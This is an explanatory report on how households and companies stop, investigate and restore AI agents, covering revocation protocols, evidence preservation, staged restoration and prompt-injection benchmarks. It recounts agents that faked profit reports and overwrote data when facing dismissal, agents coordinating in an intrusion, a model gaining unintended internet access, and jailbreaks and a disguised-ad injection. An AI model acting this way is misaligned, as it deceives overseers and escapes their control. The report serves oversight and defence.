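A gate of this kind works where the owner controls the tools. Work that has spread to several companies' systems is harder to account for. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) ask how anyone could establish that such work has ended.

They start with a counterexample, which might look like this in a household. Anna and Ben share a travel agent program on a remote server. Anna's assistant reserves a hotel room and puts a message in the program's queue asking it to complete the booking. Anna then changes her mind. She cancels the task and receives a confirmation, revokes the assistant's token, and sees that its process on her laptop has ended. But the message was already in the queue, so the travel program can still book the room.

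All three signals were accurate but narrow. The confirmation showed that some system had accepted a cancellation request. The revocation made one token useless, and the end of the process meant that one program on one laptop had stopped. Zhu and Wang note that cancellation is also a request in two standards for connecting agents, MCP (to tools) and A2A (to other agents), and doesn't guarantee that the underlying work has stopped. Their counterexample is reasoned from how such systems work, and they don't claim to have seen it happen.

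Anna could have the travel program shut down altogether, but that would also stop it from buying Ben's train tickets, which have nothing to do with her. Leaving it running is no better, because her booking might then go through under Ben's permission.

Zhu and Wang instead trace each piece of work to the permission it is using. Work that uses Anna's permission has to stop unless Ben's permission would be enough for exactly the same job and the system formally switches the job to it. A job that needs both permissions ends when either person withdraws theirs.

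Their protocol carries out the withdrawal in four steps:

1. A central record retires Anna's permission, so that nobody can issue new tokens or start new subtasks under it.
2. Every service where an action could become final installs a fence, a rule that rejects later attempts under the retired permission.
3. Each service reports what it accepted before its fence went up and what is still open.
4. A coordinator checks that every message between services has a recorded outcome.

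Without the last step, two services could each report an empty queue while a message was travelling between them.

The protocol then gives one of three verdicts. "Stopped" means that the evidence is complete and the old permission can't produce any new action. "Not stopped" means that the evidence shows some work is still live. "Cannot tell" means that some evidence is missing, such as a reply from one of the services. The protocol never treats a missing reply as "stopped", however long the wait. A "stopped" verdict doesn't mean that earlier actions have been undone, and the travel program may still be processing Ben's tickets.

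Zhu and Wang tested the protocol in 17 scenarios on a local machine, and all came out as expected. A late action went through in both scenarios that relied on cancellation alone. It also went through when the central record had retired the permission but the service had no fence. When the permission had been retired and the service had a fence, the service rejected the action. This supports their view that the fence is what stops late actions, but the services were simulations they had written themselves.

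If a service offers no way to install a fence or check on old work, the only possible result is "cannot tell". Somebody cutting off a household assistant will probably get that result often. They can still apply the idea by listing every service the assistant used, checking each for pending work, and marking a service as unknown if the check is inconclusive.

### Other models and other copies

Shutting down the model may not end the task either, since the harness can switch to another model. The replacement can resume at the next step because the harness sends it the same conversation, stored memory and instructions. Developers often set up a second model to cover ordinary outages, so this can happen without anyone plotting an escape. The replacement might refuse something the first model was willing to do, or it might make new mistakes.

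A revoked mailbox token is useless to any model, but copies of the harness may exist elsewhere, such as in a backup, on an old laptop or on a server the owner once rented to try it out. Changing the settings on the current laptop does not affect these copies, and if one has its own mailbox token, the owner must also revoke that token.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA Today that stopping an AI system within one building or data centre could be "trivially easy", for example by cutting the power or blocking the internet. Stopping an agent on a household laptop is at least as simple, as long as everything the agent started is still on the laptop.

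An automatic cut-off may also come too late or not at all. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that kill switches might not work well for agents, because somebody has to anticipate and specify the events that trigger them. A rule that cuts access after fifty deletions in a minute might have limited the damage to Summer Yue's inbox, but one email quoting a client the wrong price would not trigger it.

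Cutting the agent off can't recall that email, and the owner may have to honour the price. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for a legal and technical system to govern agents, explains that under common law, revocation ends an agent's actual authority but not necessarily its apparent authority. If the owner has let others believe the agent can act on the owner's behalf, someone who deals with it in good faith and hasn't heard of the revocation can still hold the owner to the deal.

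The rule comes from cases about human agents. In *Drew v Nunn*, an English case from 1879, a man led a trader to believe that somebody could act for him. The man then became insane, which ended that person's authority, but the court still held him bound because the trader didn't know about the insanity. A court might treat software differently, though an owner would be unwise to count on it.

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes automatically sending each revocation to the systems of everyone who deals with the agent, so that those systems would refuse to complete transactions with it. Until something like that exists, the owner has to tell people directly, starting with the client who received the wrong price and any business with a pending order.

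## How can access be restored safely?

The owner of the laptop assistant could reconnect it in about five minutes by signing in to the mail account, agreeing to the connection again and restarting the harness. If nothing else has changed, the strange replies will probably start again. Before restoring access, the owner needs to find out what the assistant did, repair or accept the damage, and remove the cause. The owner should then issue new credentials and restore the assistant's powers a few at a time, testing it at each stage. Perez found no law that settles when a stopped AI system may start again, so a household has to set its own conditions.

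### What the manner of the cut preserves

How much the owner can find out depends partly on how they stopped the assistant. If the laptop loses power, it keeps the files on its disk, such as the harness's transcripts and any scripts the assistant wrote, but loses whatever was running in memory. That can include the harness's latest exchange with the model and commands the harness has issued but not yet recorded.

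| | Disconnected from the network, still running | Harness force-quit | Powered off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harness's memory | Kept | Lost | Lost |
| Memory of scripts the agent started | Kept | Kept if they are still running | Lost |
| Transcripts and logs on the disk | Kept, but the agent's programs can still change them | Kept, perhaps without the last entries | Usually kept, but the last entries may be missing or damaged |
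| Records at the mail company and other services | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Further changes to files on the laptop | Possible | Possible if a script is still running | Stopped |

Perez warns that cutting the power may destroy or corrupt the logs needed to reconstruct events. One reason is that operating systems often hold new log entries in memory for a few seconds before writing them to disk.

Disconnecting is therefore the better choice when the harm comes from outgoing messages. If the assistant is deleting files on the laptop, a script can keep running without the network, and it may be worth losing the memory to save the files. Summer Yue's case was probably the first kind. If her mailbox was on a mail company's server, as most are, pulling the Mac mini's network cable would have stopped the deletions and left the harness's memory intact. That memory might have shown whether her three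 orders to stop reached the model.

With the Wi-Fi off, the owner can take a minute to collect evidence before stopping the harness. They can photograph the screen and the list of running programs, and copy the transcripts to a USB drive. Copying the laptop's whole memory takes specialist software. Capturing memory is much easier if the harness runs in a virtual machine, because most virtual machine programs can save a snapshot of the simulated computer, including its memory. The snapshot also contains the agent and its credentials, so nobody should restart the snapshot with a network connection.

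Asking the agent to stop is the worst method for preserving evidence, because it leaves the agent in control of its own records. Perez recounts a case, documented by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, in which an agent shut itself down and deleted its files on the instructions of a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. Perez also describes an experiment by Yida Lu and colleagues in which financial agents facing dismissal faked profit reports, overwrote the raw data and denied it when confronted. The experiment deliberately put the models under pressure, so it can't be used to estimate how often a household assistant would do this, but it is still a good reason not to rely on the agent's own account. The mail company's sign-in history and the hub's list of door openings are better evidence, as long as the assistant couldn't edit them.

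Few laws govern what anyone must keep. Perez found a partial rule in China, where providers of humanlike AI services must store the relevant records if they stop a service over a major security threat. In the US, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to preserve a stopped model's weights and telemetry, the measurements a system records about its own operation. Neither measure would help someone investigating a laptop.

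### What the messages showed after the Hugging Face intrusion

Saved messages changed the explanation of the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. The first account described a single AI system that had strayed while pursuing the goal of a test. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation. As Perez summarises the findings, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents had joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand the program that scored the test, and less to steal the answers.

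Hugging Face could use its own records to see what the intruders had touched, but those records would be much less useful for working out how the agents had coordinated or why. Understanding the coordination matters for the repair because a fix for one stray agent would not have dealt with hundreds working together. The conclusion about motive is less certain than the counts because it depends on interpreting what the agents wrote.

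Finding everyone affected can take longer than explaining the main event. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) that by late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents as a result of a wider review of its models' activity.

### Repairing the effects and removing the cause

The laptop's owner can now list what the assistant did and decide what to do about each item. They can delete a wrong calendar entry and recover deleted mail from the trash if the mail company hasn't emptied it. A strange reply to a client needs a correction, though the client may already have acted on it. If a result is unknown, such as whether the shop sold the printer, the owner should ask the shop before the assistant runs again.

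Backups can recover lost files, but restoring the entire laptop from yesterday's backup could also restore the harness, its scheduled jobs and whatever made the agent misbehave. Copying back only the missing files is safer. Perez recommends keeping copies of essential records where the agent has no access, because stopping an agent doesn't undo its damage to records.

The cause may be harder to find. The strange replies could come from an instruction that the harness dropped during compaction, or from a hidden instruction in an email. In the second case, the email is probably still in the mailbox, and the assistant will read it again once its access is restored. Deleting the email may not be enough, because the harness may also have saved the instruction in its memory. Clearing that memory should remove the instruction, but the owner should copy the memory first, since it may be the only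 proof of what happened.

A plausible cause may also explain only part of the fault, as compaction does in Yue's case. The owner can then still restore the assistant, but only with powers whose misuse they could tolerate.

### New credentials

The assistant should get new credentials when its access is restored, even if the old ones seem harmless. Zhu and Wang give each permission a number. Withdrawing the permission retires that number, and any later access uses the next one. A service can then accept the restored assistant and still reject a forgotten job that carries the old number. In their simulations, the service also rejected late actions that arrived after a restart or came from an old process that was still running.

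A household can get part of this protection by replacing every token and key. If the owner only deleted the old mailbox token from the laptop, they should revoke it at the mail company before approving a new connection. Otherwise a copy of the assistant on an old computer could still use the mailbox, and the owner might blame the restored assistant for what the copy did. If the mail company lists failed sign-ins, a rejected attempt with the old token would mean that a copy is still running somewhere.

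When restoring access, the owner can also fix the original setup by giving the assistant its own hub key, instead of one the whole family shares, and a calendar sign-in separate from the owner's.

### Returning powers in stages

For the laptop assistant, the stages could look like this:

1. It works on a copy of the mailbox and can reach only its model. The owner reads the replies it would have sent.
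2. It reads the real mailbox with a token that can't send or delete, and can reach only the mail company and its model. The owner reads the drafts again.
3. It can send mail, but the owner approves each message. The owner also rejects a few on purpose and checks that they stay unsent.
4. It sends mail by itself, at first only to a few people who know about the trial, and with a delay before each message leaves.
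5. It regains the calendar, and later the door, if the household still wants that.

If the assistant fails a test, it returns to the previous stage. It should start a new task rather than resume the interrupted one, since some frameworks repeat actions when they resume. At each stage, the owner should cut the assistant off once in the middle of a task to check that the cutoff still works with the new credentials.

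The second stage exists because Yue's agent followed her instruction on a toy inbox but disobeyed it on her real one. Testing on a small copy can't show how the assistant handles years of mail.

The delay in the fourth stage follows Perez's proposal that the law require a delay before certain agent actions become irreversible. His examples include a transfer that waits before settlement and a deletion that stays recoverable. Many mail services already let users delay outgoing messages, though often by only seconds.

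How long a stage should last depends on how rare the fault is. Suppose the assistant writes one bad reply in a hundred, at random. The chance that 20 replies include at least one bad one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent, so an owner who stopped after 20 would usually miss the fault. It takes about 300 replies to raise the chance to 95 per cent. A planted instruction doesn't cause bad replies at random, so an owner could read 300 good ones before the email that triggers it arrives.

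Reading replies one at a time can also miss a gradual change. Perez reports that in realistic tests agents more often drift, taking one sensible-looking step after another until they do something they shouldn't. He cites a study by Aditya Dhodapkar and Farhaan Pishori in which a simple monitor detected about 95 per cent of violations, on average nearly four steps before they happened. Most households won't have such a monitor, but the owner can read a whole day's actions in order.

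### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models, and OpenAI stopped its most capable models from using tools. Both suspensions were much larger than cutting an agent off from a single device. The companies later lifted them, but first had to decide what to fix.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, the government issued the order on foreign nationals that led Anthropic to withdraw both models from everyone. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports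 that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who found prompts that bypassed Fable's safeguards and led it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration feared hostile actors could bypass the safeguards too.

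Anthropic complied but disputed the reasons, saying that the letter gave no details of the concern and that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It later reported that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the government disclosed no specific finding that outsiders could compare with these results. Anthropic agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process with clear rules.

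The suspension left the models intact, so Anthropic could study the fault in the system where it appeared. Working with the government, it trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to catch the technique described in the report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to the company, found them extraordinarily strong. According to Perez, the models' return depended on this fix and the government's validation of it. The directive is unpublished, so outsiders can't check exactly what the government required.

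Access returned in three steps:

- On 26 June, the government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations, more than 100 companies and federal agencies by Bove's account.
- On 30 June, it lifted the export controls.
- On 1 July, Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on its own services, with other companies' cloud platforms to follow.

The model with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because the government knew who would be using it. The fourth stage for the laptop assistant applies the same idea by including a few informed recipients before everyone else.

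The fix removed one way past the safeguards. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to such techniques, and it expects people to find more of them. The new classifier stops harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, and Fable passes those requests to an older, less capable model.

### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI's pause began on 20 September 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access that OpenAI had not intended. The Press Trust of India reported that the pause covered training, evaluation and inference (running a trained model) with tools, broadly defined, for the company's most capable models. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. The pause was the company's second in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest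 Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It announced the resumption on 23 October. During the pause, it set teams of agents to try to break out of their restricted environments, then fixed the weaknesses they found and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI barred internet access before resuming, so the models got only part of their access back.

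"Confident" is a loose condition, and OpenAI itself decided when it had been met. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported other vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A household has the same weakness if the person who repaired the assistant is the only one who tests it, so someone else in the family could read the drafts in the second stage.

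### What does not come back with access

Access could be restored after both suspensions, but the lost time could not be recovered. Fable's users went without it for nearly three weeks, and anyone with a June deadline had to use another model or miss the deadline. OpenAI has said that meeting its new security standards, which included an earlier pause after the Hugging Face intrusion, brought great cost and delays to its research.

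Work also builds up while an agent is cut off. If the laptop assistant is offline for four days, it comes back to a backlog of unanswered mail, some of it out of date. It might accept an invitation to a meeting that has already happened or order something at a price that has expired. The owner should go through the backlog personally or tell the assistant to ignore anything that arrived before its return.

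Trust may take longer to recover than access, and the people who have lost trust may not be the ones who control the settings. A client who received a wrong price may want the next quote confirmed by phone, which reduces the time the assistant saves. Bove describes the relationship between Anthropic and the government after the models' return as an uneasy truce, with a continuing risk that the government could have the models turned off again. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, California sued OpenAI on 16 November, more than six weeks after training had resumed, over the July intrusion and other alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about their safety.

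## How much useful work is lost?

The owner of the laptop assistant might restore its access to the mailbox but never again let it send mail on its own. With a permanent limit like this, the assistant does a little less work every day. If the owner stops the assistant halfway through a job, that job is lost and there may be some tidying up to do. Losing the model altogether, as Fable 5's users did for nearly three weeks, affects everything they used it for. Researchers have studied these losses separately, and a figure for one is of little use in estimating the others.

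### Permanent limits

Most measurements of permanent limits come from research on prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material an agent will read. Researchers give a restricted agent a set of tasks, some with hidden instructions, and record how many tasks it completes and how many attacks succeed.

Restricted agents do well on AgentDojo (2024), the best-known test of this kind, because most of its tasks are predictable. For example, an agent asked to pay a bill stored in a file can work out before it starts that it must read the file and send the money, so it can still do the task without its other tools. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to plan as it goes, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026).

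Their own test has 60 tasks in shopping, managing code on GitHub and daily life, all of which require the agent to adapt its plan. Each task includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a login prompt on a checkout page, so an agent that ignores every outside instruction will fail. The tasks take about seven steps on average, twice as many as in AgentDojo.

Li and colleagues tried four systems that restrict what an agent can do:

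- Tool Filter reads the user's request and removes the tools that seem irrelevant before the agent starts.
- Progent sets rules about which tools the agent may use and updates them during the task.
- CaMeL turns the request into a fixed program before the agent sees any outside material, and then runs only that program.
- DRIFT also plans in advance, but a checker can allow departures from the plan.

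In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking, and the second is the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Restriction | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 / 38 | 52 / 21 | 60 / 12 | 10 / 12 |
| Tool Filter | 8 / 4 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 5 / 3 |
| Progent | 7 / 2 | 25 / 2 | 13 / 0 | 3 / 1 |
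| CaMeL | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| DRIFT | 30 / 1 | 37 / 1 | 33 / 3 | 12 / 6 |

DRIFT has the best balance between security and useful work, but with it the three stronger models still fail between 29 and 44 per cent of the tasks they could otherwise complete. Llama's apparent gain is a single task. CaMeL stopped every attack, but only because its agents completed no tasks. The low attack success rates for Tool Filter and Progent may partly have the same cause.

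For example, suppose the laptop's owner asks the assistant to buy a printer. A filter lets it use the shop and the bank but blocks the mailbox, because email seems unrelated to the task. At checkout, the shop emails a login code that the assistant can't read. Progent can correct such a mistake during the task, but it also makes new ones. Li and colleagues found that Progent's errors built up over long tasks until the agent had almost no useful tools left.

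A household would probably lose less than these figures suggest. Li and colleagues told the agents to finish without asking the user to confirm anything, because agents that stopped to ask got no further, but a real owner could read out the login code. The systems also had to guess which tools to allow for each request, whereas an owner who forbids sending mail loses only the jobs that involve it. The four models are also fairly old. Li and colleagues chose them because newer ones were probably trained on the standard attacks, though they report that the restrictions also did badly with GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5.

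Training the model differently may preserve more useful work than taking away its tools. Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to follow the user and ignore instructions in outside material, completed 55 per cent of the tasks, and 9 per cent of attacks succeeded. That success rate is too high for an agent with access to a bank account, but might be acceptable for one that sorts photographs.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to restrict, because the same click can close a window or delete a folder. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the planning model never sees the screen. That model writes a complete plan in advance, with branches for whatever might come up. A second model looks at the screen and answers narrow questions, such as whether a cookie notice is visible, and the software follows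 the matching branch. Because the plan is already written, text on the screen can't add a step to it.

Researchers tested this restriction on OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. Without the restriction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 of the tasks that a program can check. With it, the agent completed 31 of those 109 on the first attempt (28 per cent) and 62 within five attempts (57 per cent). The higher figure assumes that somebody can pick out a successful attempt from the five. On a personal device, a failed first attempt may already have sent the wrong file, so 28 per cent is closer to what an owner would experience. That figure may slightly overstate the loss, since even the unrestricted agent might not complete all 109 tasks again.

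UI-TARS, a small open model, completed fewer tasks on its first attempt under the restriction, 51 compared with 60, counting only tasks that a program can check. Its score rose from 24 to 29 per cent with the restriction, but the restricted agent had three attempts at each task.

The restricted agent also processed nearly twice as much text, which makes it more expensive to run. Some attacks could still succeed. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. The plan already had a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site.

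In two other experiments, attacks also got past limits. *ToolFence* (2026) describes a system that checks each action against a contract for the task. On long tasks, between 20 and 38 per cent of attacks still succeeded, depending on the model, and every other defence in the comparison did worse. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026), an average of 91 per cent of attacks succeeded against agents that decided one step at a time, and 79 per cent against agents that planned first. Planning first is a mild restriction, but it may still make an agent less able to handle surprises.

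### Approval prompts

The owner can also let the assistant keep all its powers but require it to ask before using the risky ones. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), agents with such an approval step completed all 97 of AgentDojo's harmless tasks, with an average of 0.75 approval requests per task. At that rate, an owner who delegated twenty such tasks a day would have to answer about fifteen requests. Software stood in for the person approving, and the tasks were predictable, so the test may understate the burden on a real owner.

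Real people take longer to answer, and sometimes they are asleep. According to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), four of the five harnesses tested wait indefinitely for an answer. If the assistant asks at midnight whether it may send an email, the job stalls until morning. This is much better than treating silence as consent, but it delays work the owner wanted done overnight.

Fatigue is a more serious problem than delay, because people who are tired of prompts stop reading them or switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 user reports about agents and files, and finds that the user's review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the actions were approved automatically. Some users turn on "YOLO mode", which allows everything, because the alternative is hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, the prompt contained too little information.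 For example, a request to run a setup script is one short line, but approving it lets any code in the script run. People write such reports when something has gone wrong, so the figures don't measure how often approval fails.

A long run of approvals is also poor evidence that the owner trusts the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of people who work with software, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. A refusal can be misleading too, because agents often respond by trying to get the same result another way, so an owner who objects to the whole idea should say so. Some participants also had agents that did more than they had asked while staying inside the folders they were allowed to use. A prompt that appears only when an agent tries to leave those folders would not catch this.

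Asking less often helps only if the remaining prompts cover the dangerous actions. *Approve What, Exactly?* includes a simulation in which each prompt makes the next approval more likely. When the agent asked only about amounts and new payees, 31 per cent of attacks succeeded, and most of those used actions that needed no approval. One attack, which split a large payment into small ones, succeeded every time until the rules limited the total, which stopped it completely. The simulation assumes how quickly people tire, so the 31 per cent is only illustrative.

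The wording of the approval prompt also matters. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that some products ask "Allow this action?" with no further detail, while many coding tools show the raw command, which few non-programmers can judge. Some agents describe the action themselves, but a model can give a reassuring reason for a dangerous command. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* therefore recommends showing the harness's own warning first. Owners can instead approve a whole plan once, which reduces the number of prompts but requires them to understand the plan.

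### Stopping a task halfway

The clearest measurements of interruption come from *AGENTSTOP* (Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to save electricity, rather than prevent harm, when an agent and its model both run on a laptop. The agent succeeded 19 per cent of the time on a set of programming tasks. A failed run took about nine minutes on average, twice as long as a successful one, and used about 3 per cent of a large laptop battery.

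AgentStop tries to detect failing runs early. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it produces, and low probabilities suggest uncertainty. AgentStop tracks the lowest probabilities at each step, how much the agent writes, and whether it repeats itself. A small program trained on earlier runs uses these to estimate the chance of success, and AgentStop ends the run if that chance is too low.

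Pham and colleagues tested AgentStop on an Apple laptop with two versions of the open model Qwen3, each with about 30 billion parameters. The tasks were programming and answering questions using web searches. AgentStop reduced the energy wasted on failed runs by 15 to 20 per cent and lost less than 5 per cent of the successes, which is at most four of the 94 successes on the programming tasks.

Its predictions are only moderately accurate. Given one run that will succeed and one that will fail, it identifies which is which 60 to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With a much smaller version of Qwen3, it did no better than guessing. Stopping runs too readily can even increase the energy wasted, because the energy already used on runs that would have succeeded is lost.

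The loss of useful work is small only if the owner is free to choose which runs to stop. In an emergency, the owner stops the assistant because of what it is doing, even if it is about to finish the job. On the easier set of questions, the agent answered 86 per cent correctly, so stopping a randomly chosen run early would usually have ended one that was going to succeed.

Pham and colleagues let every run finish and then calculated what earlier stops would have saved, so the experiment also left no tasks half-finished. The agents were answering questions or changing code in isolated test environments, so even a real stop could not have left anyone with a flight booked but no hotel. An emergency stop on a personal device can do that, and the owner then has to finish the job or undo it. Pham and colleagues suggest saving partial progress so that a stopped run can restart from a checkpoint or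 pass to another model, but they haven't tested this.

The security company Check Point argues that stopping an agent should be a last resort, because a stop can leave a software migration or a customer's request unfinished, and because users will find ways around controls that interrupt them too readily, the Finnish technology site ETN reports. Check Point would stop an agent at once if an attacker had taken it over. For an overzealous agent, it prefers "steering", in which software blocks the dangerous action and offers the agent a safe alternative. In the company's own tests, steering prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and the agents completed nearly as many tasks as they did with no controls. Check Point sells security products, and these were laboratory tests, so independent researchers should repeat them.

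### Losing a whole service

The best evidence on the sudden loss of an AI service is from 2023, when Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. Italians lost access at the start of April and got it back four weeks later. Programmers in neighbouring countries kept their access, so economists could compare them with programmers in Italy.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared the four working days before Italy's ban with the first four after it, then compared the change in Italy with the change in the other three countries. They stopped after four days because the next day was Good Friday.

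Overall, the ban had no clear effect on how much code Italians produced, but they closed fewer issues, which are reported bugs and requests. On an average day about 1.4 per cent of users closed one, and the ban lowered that by roughly 0.45 percentage points. Less experienced users became slightly more productive. Their chance of producing anything on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 23 per cent, and project owners accepted more of their changes. The effect peaked two days after the ban and then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that these users had been losing time to wrong answers from ChatGPT, or that it had distracted them.

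Their results changed between drafts. The first version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported a short-lived fall in productivity.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same ban and reached nearly the opposite conclusion about beginners. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for sixteen weeks. Productivity in Italy fell by 6.4 per cent during the ban. The average Italian user made about six contributions a week, so the drop amounts to roughly one fewer contribution every two or three weeks. Among the newest quarter of users, productivity fell by 15.2 per cent and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended. More experienced users showed no significant change.

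The short length of Kreitmeir and Raschky's study can't fully explain why the two teams disagree. Bonabi and colleagues say a few days is too short to show the effect, but their own estimates show the largest fall, about 8 per cent, in the first week of the ban, which includes all four of the days Kreitmeir and Raschky studied after it began. The two teams also define beginners differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky include anyone who joined GitHub in 2017 or later, about half their sample, and some of those people had six years' experience. This may account for part of the disagreement, but the effect on beginners remains uncertain.

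Workarounds probably hid some of the loss. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a jump in Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, and in the use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Bonabi and colleagues tried to rule out this problem by looking only at the first week, when they assumed few people would have a VPN. But the jump came within days, so that check is not very convincing. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, also stayed available, although Bonabi and colleagues found no sign that many Italians switched to it.

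We can't learn much from either study about cutting an agent off from a laptop. The ban took the model away from people, while a device cut-off only stops it from using their devices. The owner can still ask a chatbot to draft a reply, then paste it into an email. Also, ChatGPT in 2023 mostly gave advice, which programmers had to apply themselves. Someone who relies on an agent to do the whole job could lose more, unless they can switch the harness to another model.

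There seems to be no comparable study of an outage or suspension in 2025 or 2026, including the withdrawal of Fable 5. The available evidence is mostly warnings. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio says that suddenly losing a model could disrupt a firm's work overnight. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, expects smaller companies to suffer more because they are more likely to depend on the same few models. Both recommend having a fallback. For a household, that could be as simple as knowing how to pay the bills without the assistant.

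### Does a dependable stop lead people to delegate more?

Supporters of kill switches argue that people may give an agent more to do if they know they can stop it, and that this extra work could outweigh the work lost to occasional stops. Barlet told ITPro that uncertainty is often a bigger obstacle to adoption than regulation, and that the right safeguards can increase confidence. Guccione said a kill switch would let organisations rely on controls they can check for themselves instead of on a vendor's promises.

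This is plausible, since the laptop's owner might well let the assistant send mail if a tested switch could cut it off in seconds. But neither Barlet nor Guccione offers measurements, both work for companies that sell security products, and nobody else seems to have tested the claim.

The evidence on approval prompts suggests that many people give agents more power without waiting for a reliable way to stop them. Users who turn on YOLO mode let the agent act without approval because they are tired of being asked. Organisations may also be unwilling to wait. ITPro cites a survey by the software company Kiteworks of 459 security and compliance professionals, in which 79 per cent had no tested way to shut down a running agent. If most of their organisations already use agents, the lack of a tested shutdown hasn't done much to deter them.

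An experiment could settle the matter fairly cheaply. Researchers could give new users the same assistant and give a random half of them a stop button, which those users would first try out and see work. After a month, the researchers would compare which powers each half had granted the assistant and how many jobs it had finished. They should also count its mistakes, because people who trust the button may watch the assistant less closely.

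## When is containment worth the lost evidence and action?

If the laptop assistant is cut off, the owner loses information as well as work, because the assistant also uses its access to learn about the owner's situation, check its beliefs, and see whether its last action worked. The calendar may show that the owner is on a plane until four, so there is no point in asking a question before then. A recent email may show that the dentist has moved, although the assistant's notes still give the old address. After the assistant orders a printer, the shop's confirmation shows that the order went through.

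Without access to personal devices, the assistant still has its notes, but it can't tell which are out of date. It has to guess, ask someone or leave the matter alone.

### What one email is worth

Take an invented case. The assistant has lost the mailbox but still has an account with a hotel booking site, where it finds two rooms booked for the same night. It puts the probability that the second is a duplicate at 0.7. Otherwise, the owner booked it for a colleague. Cancelling a duplicate saves $200. Cancelling the colleague's room costs $500, because a replacement at short notice is expensive. If the assistant cancels without checking, the average result is:

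0.7 × $200 − 0.3 × $500 = −$10

Abstaining gains and loses nothing, so the assistant should abstain. But the confirmation email names the guest, so if the assistant can read it first, it cancels only a real duplicate, for an average gain of 0.7 × $200 = $140. Access to that email is worth $140, the difference between the best decision with it and the best decision without it. Decision theorists call this the value of information, an idea that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to Lindley (1956) and Howard (1966).

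The email would be worth less if the assistant were more certain either way. At a probability of 0.95, cancelling without reading the email already gains $165 on average, and reading it adds only $25. At 0.1, the assistant would abstain without the email, and reading it adds $20. The email's value peaks at a probability of about 0.71, where cancelling and abstaining are equally good. If the email were unclear and the assistant read it correctly only nine times in ten, its value would fall to $111.

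The owner also knows whose room it is. If they can answer before the deadline for free cancellation, the only harm from the cut-off is an interruption. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built an agent that weighs the benefit of an answer against the burden of asking. It estimates how likely each possible answer is and how much better its decision would be after hearing it, then subtracts a fixed penalty per question. It asks only if the result is positive.

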